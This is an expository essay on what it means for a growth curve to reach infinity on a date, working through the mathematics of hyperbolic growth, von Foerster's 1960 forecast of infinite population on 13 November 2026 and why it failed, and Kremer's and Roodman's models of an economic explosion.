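# Singularities as forecasts: what it means when a curve of progress runs to infinity on a date

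## What it means for a growth curve to reach infinity

The idea that human progress is heading for a singularity, a date at which its curve turns vertical or past which forecasting fails, goes back in print at least to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). The paper is an obituary of Ulam's friend, who had helped to found game theory and electronic computing. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the quickening pace of technology. He wrote that this pace "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on as before.

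The remark contains no date and no quantity that becomes infinite. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well behaved, most simply because its value grows without limit. An essential singularity is a worse kind, near which the function comes arbitrarily close to every value. Ulam did not say how literally he or von Neumann took the term. He did write that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and singularities obstruct it. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

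Others have since put equations and dates to the idea for world population (predicted to reach infinity on 13 November 2026), the world economy, technology and AI. The meaning of such a date depends on the equation behind it, and growth that looks explosive often has no such date.

### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is the familiar case. Write N for the quantity, t for time and a for a constant, and the equation is

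dN/dt = aN

The left side is the speed at which N rises. Dividing it by N gives a, so the percentage growth rate is constant. The doubling time, 0.693/a, is constant too. At 2% a year, N doubles about every 35 years for as long as the equation holds. Only a finite number of doublings fit before any given date, so N is finite on every date.

A small change to the equation removes that guarantee:

dN/dt = aN^(1+e), with e greater than 0

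The percentage growth rate is now aN^e, which rises with N. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, derive the equation above from the logistic equation, in which a population grows towards a ceiling set by its environment. They let the ceiling rise as a power of the population, reasoning that people invent farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If the ceiling stays far above the population, the term that slows growth becomes negligible, leaving the equation above.

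To solve it, put everything that involves N on one side:

N^(-1-e) dN = a dt

Integrate both sides from the start, when t = 0 and N has the value N0:

(N0^(-e) - N^(-e)) / e = at

Rearranged, this is

N^(-e) = N0^(-e) - eat

The right side begins at a positive number and falls at a steady pace, so it must hit zero, and it does so when t equals 1/(e a N0^e). The left side is 1 divided by N^e, which can approach zero only if N grows past every finite value. That moment is the critical time, t*. Measured back from t*, the solution takes a simpler form:

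N = K / (t* - t)^(1/e)

where K is a constant, equal to (ea)^(-1/e). This is hyperbolic growth, and mathematicians say that it has a finite-time singularity, or that it blows up.

The date t* depends on the starting value N0 and does not appear in the original equation, which is why Johansen and Sornette call the singularity "movable". Two populations that obey the same law with the same constants reach infinity on different dates if one of them starts larger. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the date from measurements, and an error in N0, a or e shifts the estimate. At some singularities, the quantity stays finite and only its slope becomes infinite. In an example from Johansen and Sornette, the curve stops at a height of about 2.72 at time 0.368.

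Under this formula, N doubles whenever the time left before t* shrinks to 2^(-e) of its former length, so each doubling takes a fraction 1 - 2^(-e) of the time left. If e = 1, that fraction is one half. Forty years before t*, the next doubling takes twenty years, the one after that ten, and the one after that five. Plotted against the calendar, the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. The lecture slides in RPI's *Human Population 2018* (2018) use that straight line as the sign of hyperbolic growth.

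For other values of e, each doubling still takes a fixed fraction of the time remaining, but the fraction is different. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through a case with e = 0.39, where the fraction is about 24%. They set the initial growth rate to one that, if held constant, would double the quantity every 4.5 months. Blow-up comes after 16.65 months, and the first doubling takes 3.94 months because growth speeds up along the way. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months instead, blow-up comes after 19.00 months. They offer these numbers only as an illustration, but the two readings of "doubling time" give dates more than two months apart.

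Double-exponential growth is faster than exponential growth but slower than hyperbolic growth, and popular discussion often confuses it with one or the other. The logarithm of N grows exponentially, following the equation dN/dt = cN log N. The percentage growth rate is proportional to log N, so it rises without limit. The curve eventually overtakes every exponential, but it still has a finite value on every date. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose books made "the singularity" a popular term, had this kind of curve in mind. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, he thought a true mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

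Economists have separate names for the two accelerating cases. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek use "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time, and "Type II" for growth fast enough to produce infinite output in finite time. The terms come from Aghion, Jones and Jones, who define Type II as a mathematical singularity. Hyperbolic growth is Type II, so its curve reaches infinity on a particular date, while double-exponential growth is Type I and has no such date.

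### Infinitely many doublings in twenty years

It can seem like a trick of algebra that a quantity should double infinitely often before a fixed date. Arithmetic makes it plainer. Suppose the first doubling takes d years and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took. The total time is

d + dr + dr² + dr³ + ...

which adds up to d/(1 - r) as long as r is below 1. With d = 10 and r = 0.5 the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and all of them fit into 20 years. After ten doublings the quantity is about a thousand times its starting size and a week remains. After twenty it is about a million times its starting size, with ten minutes to go. This is the hyperbola again, since r is the same number as 2^(-e), and r = 0.5 corresponds to e = 1.

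The total is sensitive to r. With the first doubling still at 10 years, r = 0.6 gives 25 years, r = 0.8 gives 50 and r = 0.9 gives 100. At r = 1 the growth is exponential and never reaches infinity on a finite date. A forecaster who estimates r from three or four doublings and is off by 0.1 may misplace the date by five years or by fifty, depending on r.

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff applied the same sum to computers. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the processors, then each doubling halves the calendar time to the next one, and 2 + 1 + ½ + ... comes to four years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds a 10% gain in intelligence at every step, so that speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within those four years. He notes that the laws of physics rule out a literal infinity,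 because the steps can't continue forever. But he concludes that the process might still run up to the physical limits, and that human thinking is probably far below them.

Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves produce a date. Take a double-exponential curve whose first doubling also lasts 10 years. Its next doublings can take 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 years, getting shorter for ever, and yet their sum has no limit, because each is a larger fraction of the one before. On that curve a century holds 1,023 doublings, an absurd number but a finite one. Here are the three curves side by side, as multiples of the starting value, each with a first doubling of 10 years:

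| Years from the start | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 4 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 6.64 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 7.85 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | no meaning |

For the first ten years, the last two columns never differ by more than a third of one per cent. Few historical series are nearly that accurate, so halfway to the supposed date, a forecaster could not tell from the data whether the date exists. The curves separate clearly only in the second half, when there is less time left to act on the difference. After year 20, the hyperbolic formula returns negative numbers (-2 at year 30), which make no sense for a population or an economy.

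### Three claims under one word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Interpreting a dated forecast requires distinguishing three of them.

Divergence is the claim that some quantity goes to infinity on a particular date. Sandberg lists it as "infinite progress" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the word "singularity" has led critics to assume that everyone who uses it means divergence, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

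A prediction horizon is a limit on how far ahead a forecaster can predict. In the best-known version, from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the limit is the arrival of minds greater than ours. The future could be unpredictable even if growth were slow and no quantity became infinite. A forecaster who learns more may also be able to predict further ahead, whereas the critical time of a given equation is the same for everyone.

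Regime change means that the process that produces the data starts to work differently around some date, so the old equation no longer applies. Johansen and Sornette interpret their own curves this way. They regard every singularity as an idealisation that does not exist in nature, and they compare the critical time to the point at which a substance changes phase.

If a quantity cannot be infinite, and a hyperbola has described it well so far, then the hyperbola must stop describing it at some moment before t*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to physics, where a singularity in a model often shows researchers that the model fails there because it omits something. This argument from divergence to regime change is sound, but it gives only a latest date for the change. The change could come a week or a century before t*, and it could be just a slowdown.

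Sometimes a model's derivation shows why it breaks down as the curve nears infinity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) assumes that a larger population makes each member more productive, then simplifies its equation by treating this feedback term as small. The simplified equation gives a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a critical time. Near that time the population is enormous, so the feedback term is no longer small and the simplification is no longer valid.

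Some economists, in work that Sandberg quotes, follow Robert Solow in holding that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and they reject any equation that implies it. They also reject slower-than-exponential laws, because these imply that knowledge began from zero at a finite date in the past. That leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that nobody has to believe an abstract model for all time, and that a hyperbola may fit the present and near future better than an exponential does, even though it fails later. Sandberg's view seems better, since there is no special reason to expect an exponential to hold forever on a finite planet either. But it means that a hyperbola is credible only until some time before the date when it reaches infinity.

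Current use of the word "singularity" no longer refers to curves. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk agreed. A critical time has no duration, so nobody can be "in" one. An analyst who disagreed with Altman asked whether AI systems now set their own goals and sustain themselves, which is a question about a change of regime. Chalmers likewise takes the core sense of the word to be an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything runs to infinity.

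A year earlier, Altman had said that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", a line quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. That describes an exponential exactly, since its steep part always lies just ahead of the viewer and recedes as the viewer advances. But the vertical part of a hyperbola stays at t* however close the viewer comes.

Perspective drawing is another such case. An artist standing on a straight railway line draws the rails as meeting at a point on the horizon. The distance from the artist to any sleeper is then a constant divided by the gap on the paper between that sleeper and the horizon line. This is the hyperbola with e = 1, so the distance doubles when the gap halves and becomes infinite when the gap reaches zero. The meeting point has an exact, measurable position on the paper, but the actual rails stay the same width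 apart and never meet. The critical time of a fitted curve is also exact, but the forecasts leave open whether it marks anything in the actual course of progress.

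## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known dated singularity is in a forecast of world population. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. The paper's full title gives the day as Friday, 13 November. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, the senior author, was a physicist and an expert in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

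About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, but for some thirty years after 1960 the formula had tracked the real population better than most demographers' projections did.

### Why more people might grow faster

Let a stand for births minus deaths, per person per year. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population fills its space, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier prey. If a falls linearly as the population grows, the population follows the logistic equation and levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes grow roughly this way.

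Von Foerster and colleagues accepted the usual account for creatures that cannot communicate, and for whom one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People, they argued, can form coalitions. As the coalitions grow and merge, the whole population comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition should cope better with hazards and should also live better than nature alone would allow, so a should rise with the population N. They proposed

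a = a0 N^(1/k)

where a0 and k are constants to estimate from data. Multiplying by the number of people gives the growth of the whole population:

dN/dt = a0 N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the hyperbolic equation with e = 1/k, so it has a critical time t*.

They pointed to the rise of cities and mass communication as signs that human coalitions were growing. They did not measure coalitions, so a good fit would support the shape of their curve without showing that coalitions had produced it. Other mechanisms lead to the same shape. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, recalls that he derived it in 1976 by assuming that more people make more innovations, which let more people live. The economist Michael Kremer published a simpler version in 1993. André de Cailleux had already noticed the curve in population figures nine years before the 1960 forecast.

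### The fit and the date

The Illinois group searched the literature for estimates of world population and discarded those that seemed to be copies of one another. That left 24, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960. They then used least squares, a method that picks the constants with the smallest total squared error, and obtained:

- t* = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, give or take 0.14 × 10^11
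- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The formula is therefore

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 - t)^0.990

and the typical (root mean square) deviation of the 24 estimates from it is about 7%. Since k is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left: 34 years from the start of 1960, then 17, then 8.

The 7% deviation over two millennia depends on the population estimates that were available in 1960. Compared with later estimates, the hyperbola describes recent centuries much better than ancient ones. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million people, while the average of the later estimates that Taagepera collected is 214 million. By 1900 the gap has narrowed to about 10%.

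The fit gave a date of 2026.87, which falls in the middle of November, and the 13th is within the rounding. The 13th was also von Foerster's birthday, and for that reason Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. International Business Times UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the 1960 paper does not explain the choice. Either way, the day carried no information, because the fit had an error of five and a half years on each side and allowed any date from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032.

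Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out how early someone could have found the date. They claimed that, with the population figures of his own time, Charlemagne could have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They put their own error at about 10 years. They measured the earlier errors against their own estimate, since no doomsday had happened to check it against. The errors also shrink much less as a share of the time remaining. Charlemagne lived about 1,200 years before 2026 and Elizabeth about 430, so each would have missed by roughly a quarter of that time, while 10 years is about a seventh of the 67 that remained for von Foerster and colleagues.

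They defended the forecast by noting that it extended the evidence by only 4%. That is fair about the time span, since 67 years follow nearly two thousand, but badly misleading about population. On Taagepera's averages, the population doubled not quite four times between the year 1 and 1960, while the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in the years that were left.

Run backward, the formula gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of when the universe began. The authors presented this as fun. They expected the formula to fail in the remote past, because its assumption that people communicate loses its meaning there. They saw no such obstacle in the future. Technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations, and they concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least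 three more.

### What the authors believed

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" people would multiply to infinity within 66 years. According to the magazine, he used the equation as an eye-catching way to show that a population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. The line that made the paper famous, which said that readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death", was also meant for effect.

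The argument behind the joke was serious. Since Thomas Malthus, writers on population had expected famine to end rapid growth. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that technology would keep food supplies growing, so people would have to stop population growth themselves. They called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant, and cared less about which level was chosen than about keeping to it.

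They also calculated that a population of constant size needs a birth rate equal to 1 divided by the average lifespan, which in 1960 meant cutting births by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They listed legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and space travel among the methods already under discussion, and regretted that the space travellers could not have a permit to re-enter.

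The date t* is partly a joke and partly a serious argument. In the paper's subtitle, population reaches infinity if it keeps growing as it had for two millennia, and the calculation was serious as a conditional result. When critics attacked it, the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions, according to the historian Alan MacEachern's essay in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). MacEachern, whom Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026) also quotes, notes that von Foerster had once worked as a stage magician. He describes the paper as ordinary science with an extraordinary title and conclusion.

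### The dispute, 1960 to 1987

The forecast's presentation drew attention at once. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared within about two weeks, *The New York Times* covered the story, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly used it in his comic strip *Pogo*. Demographers were less pleased, partly because the authors were outsiders. *Science* printed several letters in 1961, and some of the mathematicians and demographers who wrote to the journal called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd".

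Harold Dorn also criticized the forecast harshly in the same journal in 1962. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), he expected it to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a reply that April, listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is a result derived from stated assumptions, and a forecast includes the further claim that those assumptions will hold. The infinite population in 2026 is defensible as a projection.

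Others soon used the date to argue for their own causes. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the coming population explosion was a reason to use pesticides. In a 1971 US Supreme Court abortion case, according to The Week, the paper served as evidence that the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

Meanwhile the total population stayed above the formula's curve. James Serrin published "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in 1975, and Stuart Umpleby published an update there in 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

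### The formula against the count

The table below compares the formula's value on 1 January of each year with the recorded population, in billions. The recorded figures up to 2010 are Taagepera's averages of several published series, including the UN's. The 2023 figure is the World Bank's, as quoted by Yakovenko.

| Year | Formula | Recorded | Recorded, compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 9% above |
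| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.67 | 12% above |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | 5% above |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.02 | 13% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.86 | 37% below |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | 83% below |

For the start of 2025 the formula gives 96 billion people. Until the 1990s, though, its figures were too low. A straight line between the recorded figures for 1990 and 2000 crosses the formula's curve around 1993, and MacEachern also dates the population's departure from the formula to that year. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms has the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The choice of population series can easily account for a difference of a year.

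Official projections had also been too low, and by more than the hyperbola. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose retrospective in *Science* is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), writes that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s and that the hyperbola was consistently more accurate. Dorn was right that the forecast would fail, but it took about thirty years for this to be shown.

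It need not have taken so long. The coalition theory makes a claim about the growth rate, which should rise for as long as the population does. Here are average yearly growth rates worked out from the same figures:

| Decade | Formula | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 1990s | 3.2% | 1.3% |

In the 1970s the two rates agree almost exactly, which must have made the formula look very good. But the recorded rate had stopped rising. Annual figures place the change even earlier, with International Business Times UK putting the peak at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper. The total stayed above the curve for three more decades because it had started above it and pulled further ahead in the 1960s. The 1975 and 1987 titles suggest that their authors checked only the total, which would show the break later than the growth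 rate did.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of the forecast's timing in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Cohen added that nobody knew in 1960 that growth was about to reach its all-time peak.

### Falling birth rates

Demographers objected early on that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This limit means that the curve must fail before t*, but it allows enormous growth first. The formula's doubling time does not drop below nine months until May 2025, when the population would be about 120 billion. A stricter limit helps only a little. Suppose that a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, that each has a baby every year and that nobody dies. The population then grows by 25% a year, and the formula's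 growth rate exceeds this only from late 2022, when the population would be 46 billion.

Instead, people had fewer children. MacEachern puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960, which is almost exactly the cut that Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. This happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat. International Business Times UK lists as reasons easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, the growth of cities and changes in what families wanted.

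The birth rate has halved, but the population is still growing. By the paper's own arithmetic, the birth rate that holds a population steady is 1 divided by the average lifespan. That rate falls as people live longer, so a cut that would have stopped growth in 1960 is no longer enough.

Falling fertility also shows where the coalition theory failed. The theory assumes that a larger population lives better, and that living better raises a, the surplus of births over deaths. The second assumption was plausible for most of history, since better conditions kept more children alive. But Taagepera describes a newer effect, in which technology raises living standards and higher living standards lower the birth rate, largely through contraception. He thinks this played little part before 1900. If so, cooperation and invention went on working much as von Foerster thought, but they began to slow population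 growth instead of speeding it up. Population counts from earlier centuries could hardly have revealed this regime change.

Birchenall's diagnosis is similar. According to Nautilus, he finds the mathematics and modelling sound but thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Instead, growth stalled. On Taagepera's averages, there were slightly fewer people in the year 400 than in the year 1, while von Foerster's curve shows growth accelerating smoothly over those four centuries.

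Some coverage in November 2026 got the mathematics wrong. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), summarising an article in Ars Technica, said that von Foerster had assumed exponential growth, but an exponential curve does not reach infinity on any date. In Vienna, researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference", where they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) compared the forecast with the warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer, which spurred governments to act. The comparison gives von Foerster too much credit, because the causes usually given for the fall in births would have operated without his forecast.

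### Curves that fit the past and stay finite

Once the population had left the hyperbola, a natural project was to find a formula that keeps the good fit to the past and loses the infinity. Taagepera began by refitting the hyperbola to estimates from the years 400 to 1900 only, and obtained

N = 34.3 × 10^9 / (1980 - t)^0.70

This curve matches the averages for those 1,500 years within 5%, apart from surges around 1200 to 1300 and 1850 and a dip after the Black Death. Its critical time, when it reaches infinity, is 1980. It gives a population of 6.8 billion for 1970, when the actual population was 3.7 billion.

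Taagepera estimates that population growth began to fall short of its old pattern soon after 1900, half a century before the Illinois group did its work. He argues that the group and others placed t* too late, between 2005 and 2027, because they included twentieth-century data in which the slowdown had already begun. If he is right, the celebrated accuracy of the 1960 formula was partly luck, because the slowdown in the data made t* late enough for the curve to match the next three decades.

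To remove the infinity, Taagepera replaced the time left before 1980 with a logarithm:

N = A / [ln(B + E)]^0.70, where E = e^((1980 - t)/22.9)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, A is 3.83 billion and B is 1.28. Long before 1980, E is so large (about 10^30 in the year 400) that B makes no difference. The logarithm of E alone is (1980 - t)/22.9, which turns the formula back into the hyperbola. Long after 1980, E shrinks towards zero and leaves only ln(1.28), so N levels off at 10.2 billion. B has to be greater than 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and N would have no ceiling.

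This "tamed" curve slows down late. It takes 120 years to climb from 10% to 25% of its ceiling but only 26 years, from 2019 to 2045, to climb from 75% to 90%. It has also remained fairly accurate since publication. Taagepera's population data ended in 2010, but the curve gives 7.87 billion for the middle of 2023, a little over 2% below the World Bank's count.

Taagepera's explanation for the ceiling is less convincing than the curve. In his model, more people produce more technology, and technology raises the number of people the Earth can carry, but the amount of dry land ultimately limits that number. Growth slows as the population approaches this limit. But a shortage of land was not why people in rich countries had smaller families, and Taagepera concedes that his function does not identify the specific process behind the slowdown. He warns that "projections are not predictions", and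 that his projection holds only if the broad forces of the last 1,600 years continue.

Yakovenko, a physicist, used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single law fits them. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, and then its growth accelerated slowly, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much faster hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, noting that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000.

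His method makes the critical time easy to see. If N = C/(t* - t), then 1/N = (t* - t)/C, so a plot of 1 divided by the population is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. From about 1800 to 2000 the data lie close to such a line. After 2000 they bend away above it. To follow the bend he replaced t* - t with

√((t* - t)² + τ²)

where τ is 32 years. When t* is centuries away, τ hardly matters and the curve is a hyperbola. At t* itself the expression equals τ instead of zero, so the population reaches C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in 2030. Afterwards it falls almost as it rose, back to 5.82 billion by 2062.

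That decline comes from the chosen function, and other functions fit the older data without it. In 1996 the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed applying a similar cutoff to the yearly increase in population, so that the population levels off. Yakovenko makes a good objection that the increase would then have to peak at t*, when it had already peaked around 2000, three decades before the date his straight line gives. His argument for a decline is weaker. He reasons that society cannot keep changing on a timescale shorter than a human life, so the acceleration must end when the two become comparable. But an end to acceleration does not imply a decline, because the population could keep growing steadily.

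The UN instead bases its projections on the ages of people now alive and on trends in fertility. International Business Times UK reports that in its 2024 revision, the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Taagepera's ceiling is nearly the same, and he takes some comfort from the agreement because he used only total populations. Yakovenko's peak is more than fifty years earlier than the UN's and two billion lower. He replies that the UN has been moving its expected peak closer to the present, and that his own date is roughly compatible with the low scenarios. He adds that his main findings would stand even if the decline came a decade or two after 2030.

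The UN's projection looks much more likely. For the world's population to fall from 8.23 to 5.82 billion in 32 years, as Yakovenko forecasts, it would have to shrink by an average of about 1.1% a year. Japan, a standard example of a shrinking country, loses 0.77% a year. Yakovenko's equation leaves out age, so it cannot represent the large young generations whose children will keep the total rising for a time even where families are small. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* lists talks on his result up to August 2026. In October 2026, Popular Science put the world's population at about 8.3 billion, already slightly above his maximum. He used World Bank counts, which run a little below the UN's, so the comparison is not exact, but his date can be right only if growth stops within four years.

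## World output and the forecast of an economic explosion

World population stopped following its hyperbola because people had fewer children as they grew richer. But they kept producing more, and economists who took up the 1960 curve have applied it to the value of output instead of the number of people. In 2020 David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that output would explode to infinity in about 2047. He built on an older explanation of why a larger economy should grow faster.

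### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues had explained faster growth by human coalitions, which they never measured. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put inventors in their place. He starts from a farming economy whose output is

Y = Ap^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is a number below 1. The amount of land never changes, so each extra person adds less than the one before, and output per head falls as the population grows.

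Kremer then assumes, as Malthus did, that when output per head rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until it falls back. Better technology therefore increases population rather than output per head. With α = 2/3, population grows three times as fast as technology.

The remaining step is invention. An idea costs the same to discover whether a village or a continent uses it, and Kremer gives everybody the same chance of having one. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the rate. Technology grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive each person is, and population grows 1/(1 - α) times as fast:

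(1/p) dp/dt = gp / (1 - α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with e = 1, so it has a critical time.

Kremer tested it on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. For every extra billion people, population growth was about half a percentage point a year higher. Growth was near zero when the population was near zero, as the equation requires. When he estimated e instead of assuming it, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and where he ended the data.

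Population and technology have risen together on almost any account of history, so Kremer also looked for places that started alike but held different numbers of people. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster in technology.

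By 1500, the regions separated by the sea differed widely in technology and population density. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, which had cities and calendars, had 0.36 people per square kilometre, and Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers, had 0.026. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the odds of this ranking arising by chance at 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

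Those odds are valid only if size was the only relevant difference, but the Old World also had most of the large animals that people could domesticate. Kremer's equation also fits the ranking better than the actual numbers. When he set g to match the Old World's density, the equation gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, a sixth of his own estimate. That match also required a rate of invention about six times the one in his long-run data.

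In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to income, so technology eventually grows faster than population and people become richer. Above some level of income they have fewer children and population growth slows, so Kremer did not forecast an infinite population.

Technology might still explode, depending on how hard ideas are to find. Charles Jones, another economist, had proposed the equation

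dA/dt = gpA^φ

Kremer's simple version sets φ to 1. Jones objected that this value is arbitrary and that it implies ever faster productivity growth as population rises, which the decades after the Second World War did not show. Kremer replied with values that fit both eras, φ = 2/5 and population raised to the power 6/5. With these values, growth is hyperbolic as long as extra output leads to extra people. Once that link ends and population grows by a steady 1% a year, technology grows by a steady 2% a year and has no critical time.

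### Roodman's estimate of 2047

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He thought it measured the capacity to innovate better than population did. His series, in 1990 dollars, starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each) and reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

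For most of those twelve thousand years, the output series is based mainly on population estimates. Before 1500, it has estimates of world income per head for only the years 1 and 1000, both below $500. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per head rose in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. A good fit to ancient output therefore adds little evidence beyond the good fit to ancient population.

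His equation, with e for the exponent he calls B, is

dY = (sY^(1+e) + δY) dt + σY^(1+e/2) dW

The term with s represents output reinvested in further growth, and the term with δ, which is negative, represents wear and loss. The last term adds random shocks at every instant, and σ sets their size.

In his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman gives several reasons for including random shocks in his model. History has had plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and when growth depends on size, an early shock changes everything after it. An ordinary curve fit treats each deviation as an error that affects only its own date. The random equation also handles uneven gaps between data points, which in his series run from 5,000 years down to nine. He also hoped that, with chance included, an infinite economy would turn out to be possible but not inevitable.

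An economic explosion remained all but inevitable. Roodman estimated e at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output takes about 32% of the time left before the explosion. He then ran the equation thousands of times from 10,000 BCE to produce alternative histories. In some the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, in others not even by 5000 CE, and the median date was 1527. When he started instead from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69.

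That figure is the probability if the equation is correct, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69.

The date also depends on the data. Using population and output data going back to a million BCE, Roodman obtained 2060 with annual figures after 1950 and 2041 with one figure per decade. Johansen and Sornette had earlier arrived at 2052 by another method. Roodman's equation gives 2175 when applied to population alone. When it is applied to income per head, its median history explodes by 6600 BCE, so it clearly does not describe income per head.

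### Slower growth since 1960

Most of the actual series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories. This close match is limited evidence for his equation, because he had fitted it to the same series. He therefore also tested each point against the equation fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the points would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, it underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

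The forecast date has moved accordingly. When Roodman ended his series at 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved it sixteen years later, to 2047. With an alternative series that also ended at 2000, the median year was 2022, which has passed.

The equation forecasts growth from the level of output, without using recent growth rates. Its median forecast for 2020 was growth of about 7%, and on that path the world economy would double between 2019 and about 2028. Actual growth since 2019 has averaged about 3% a year, which would double the economy by about 2043.

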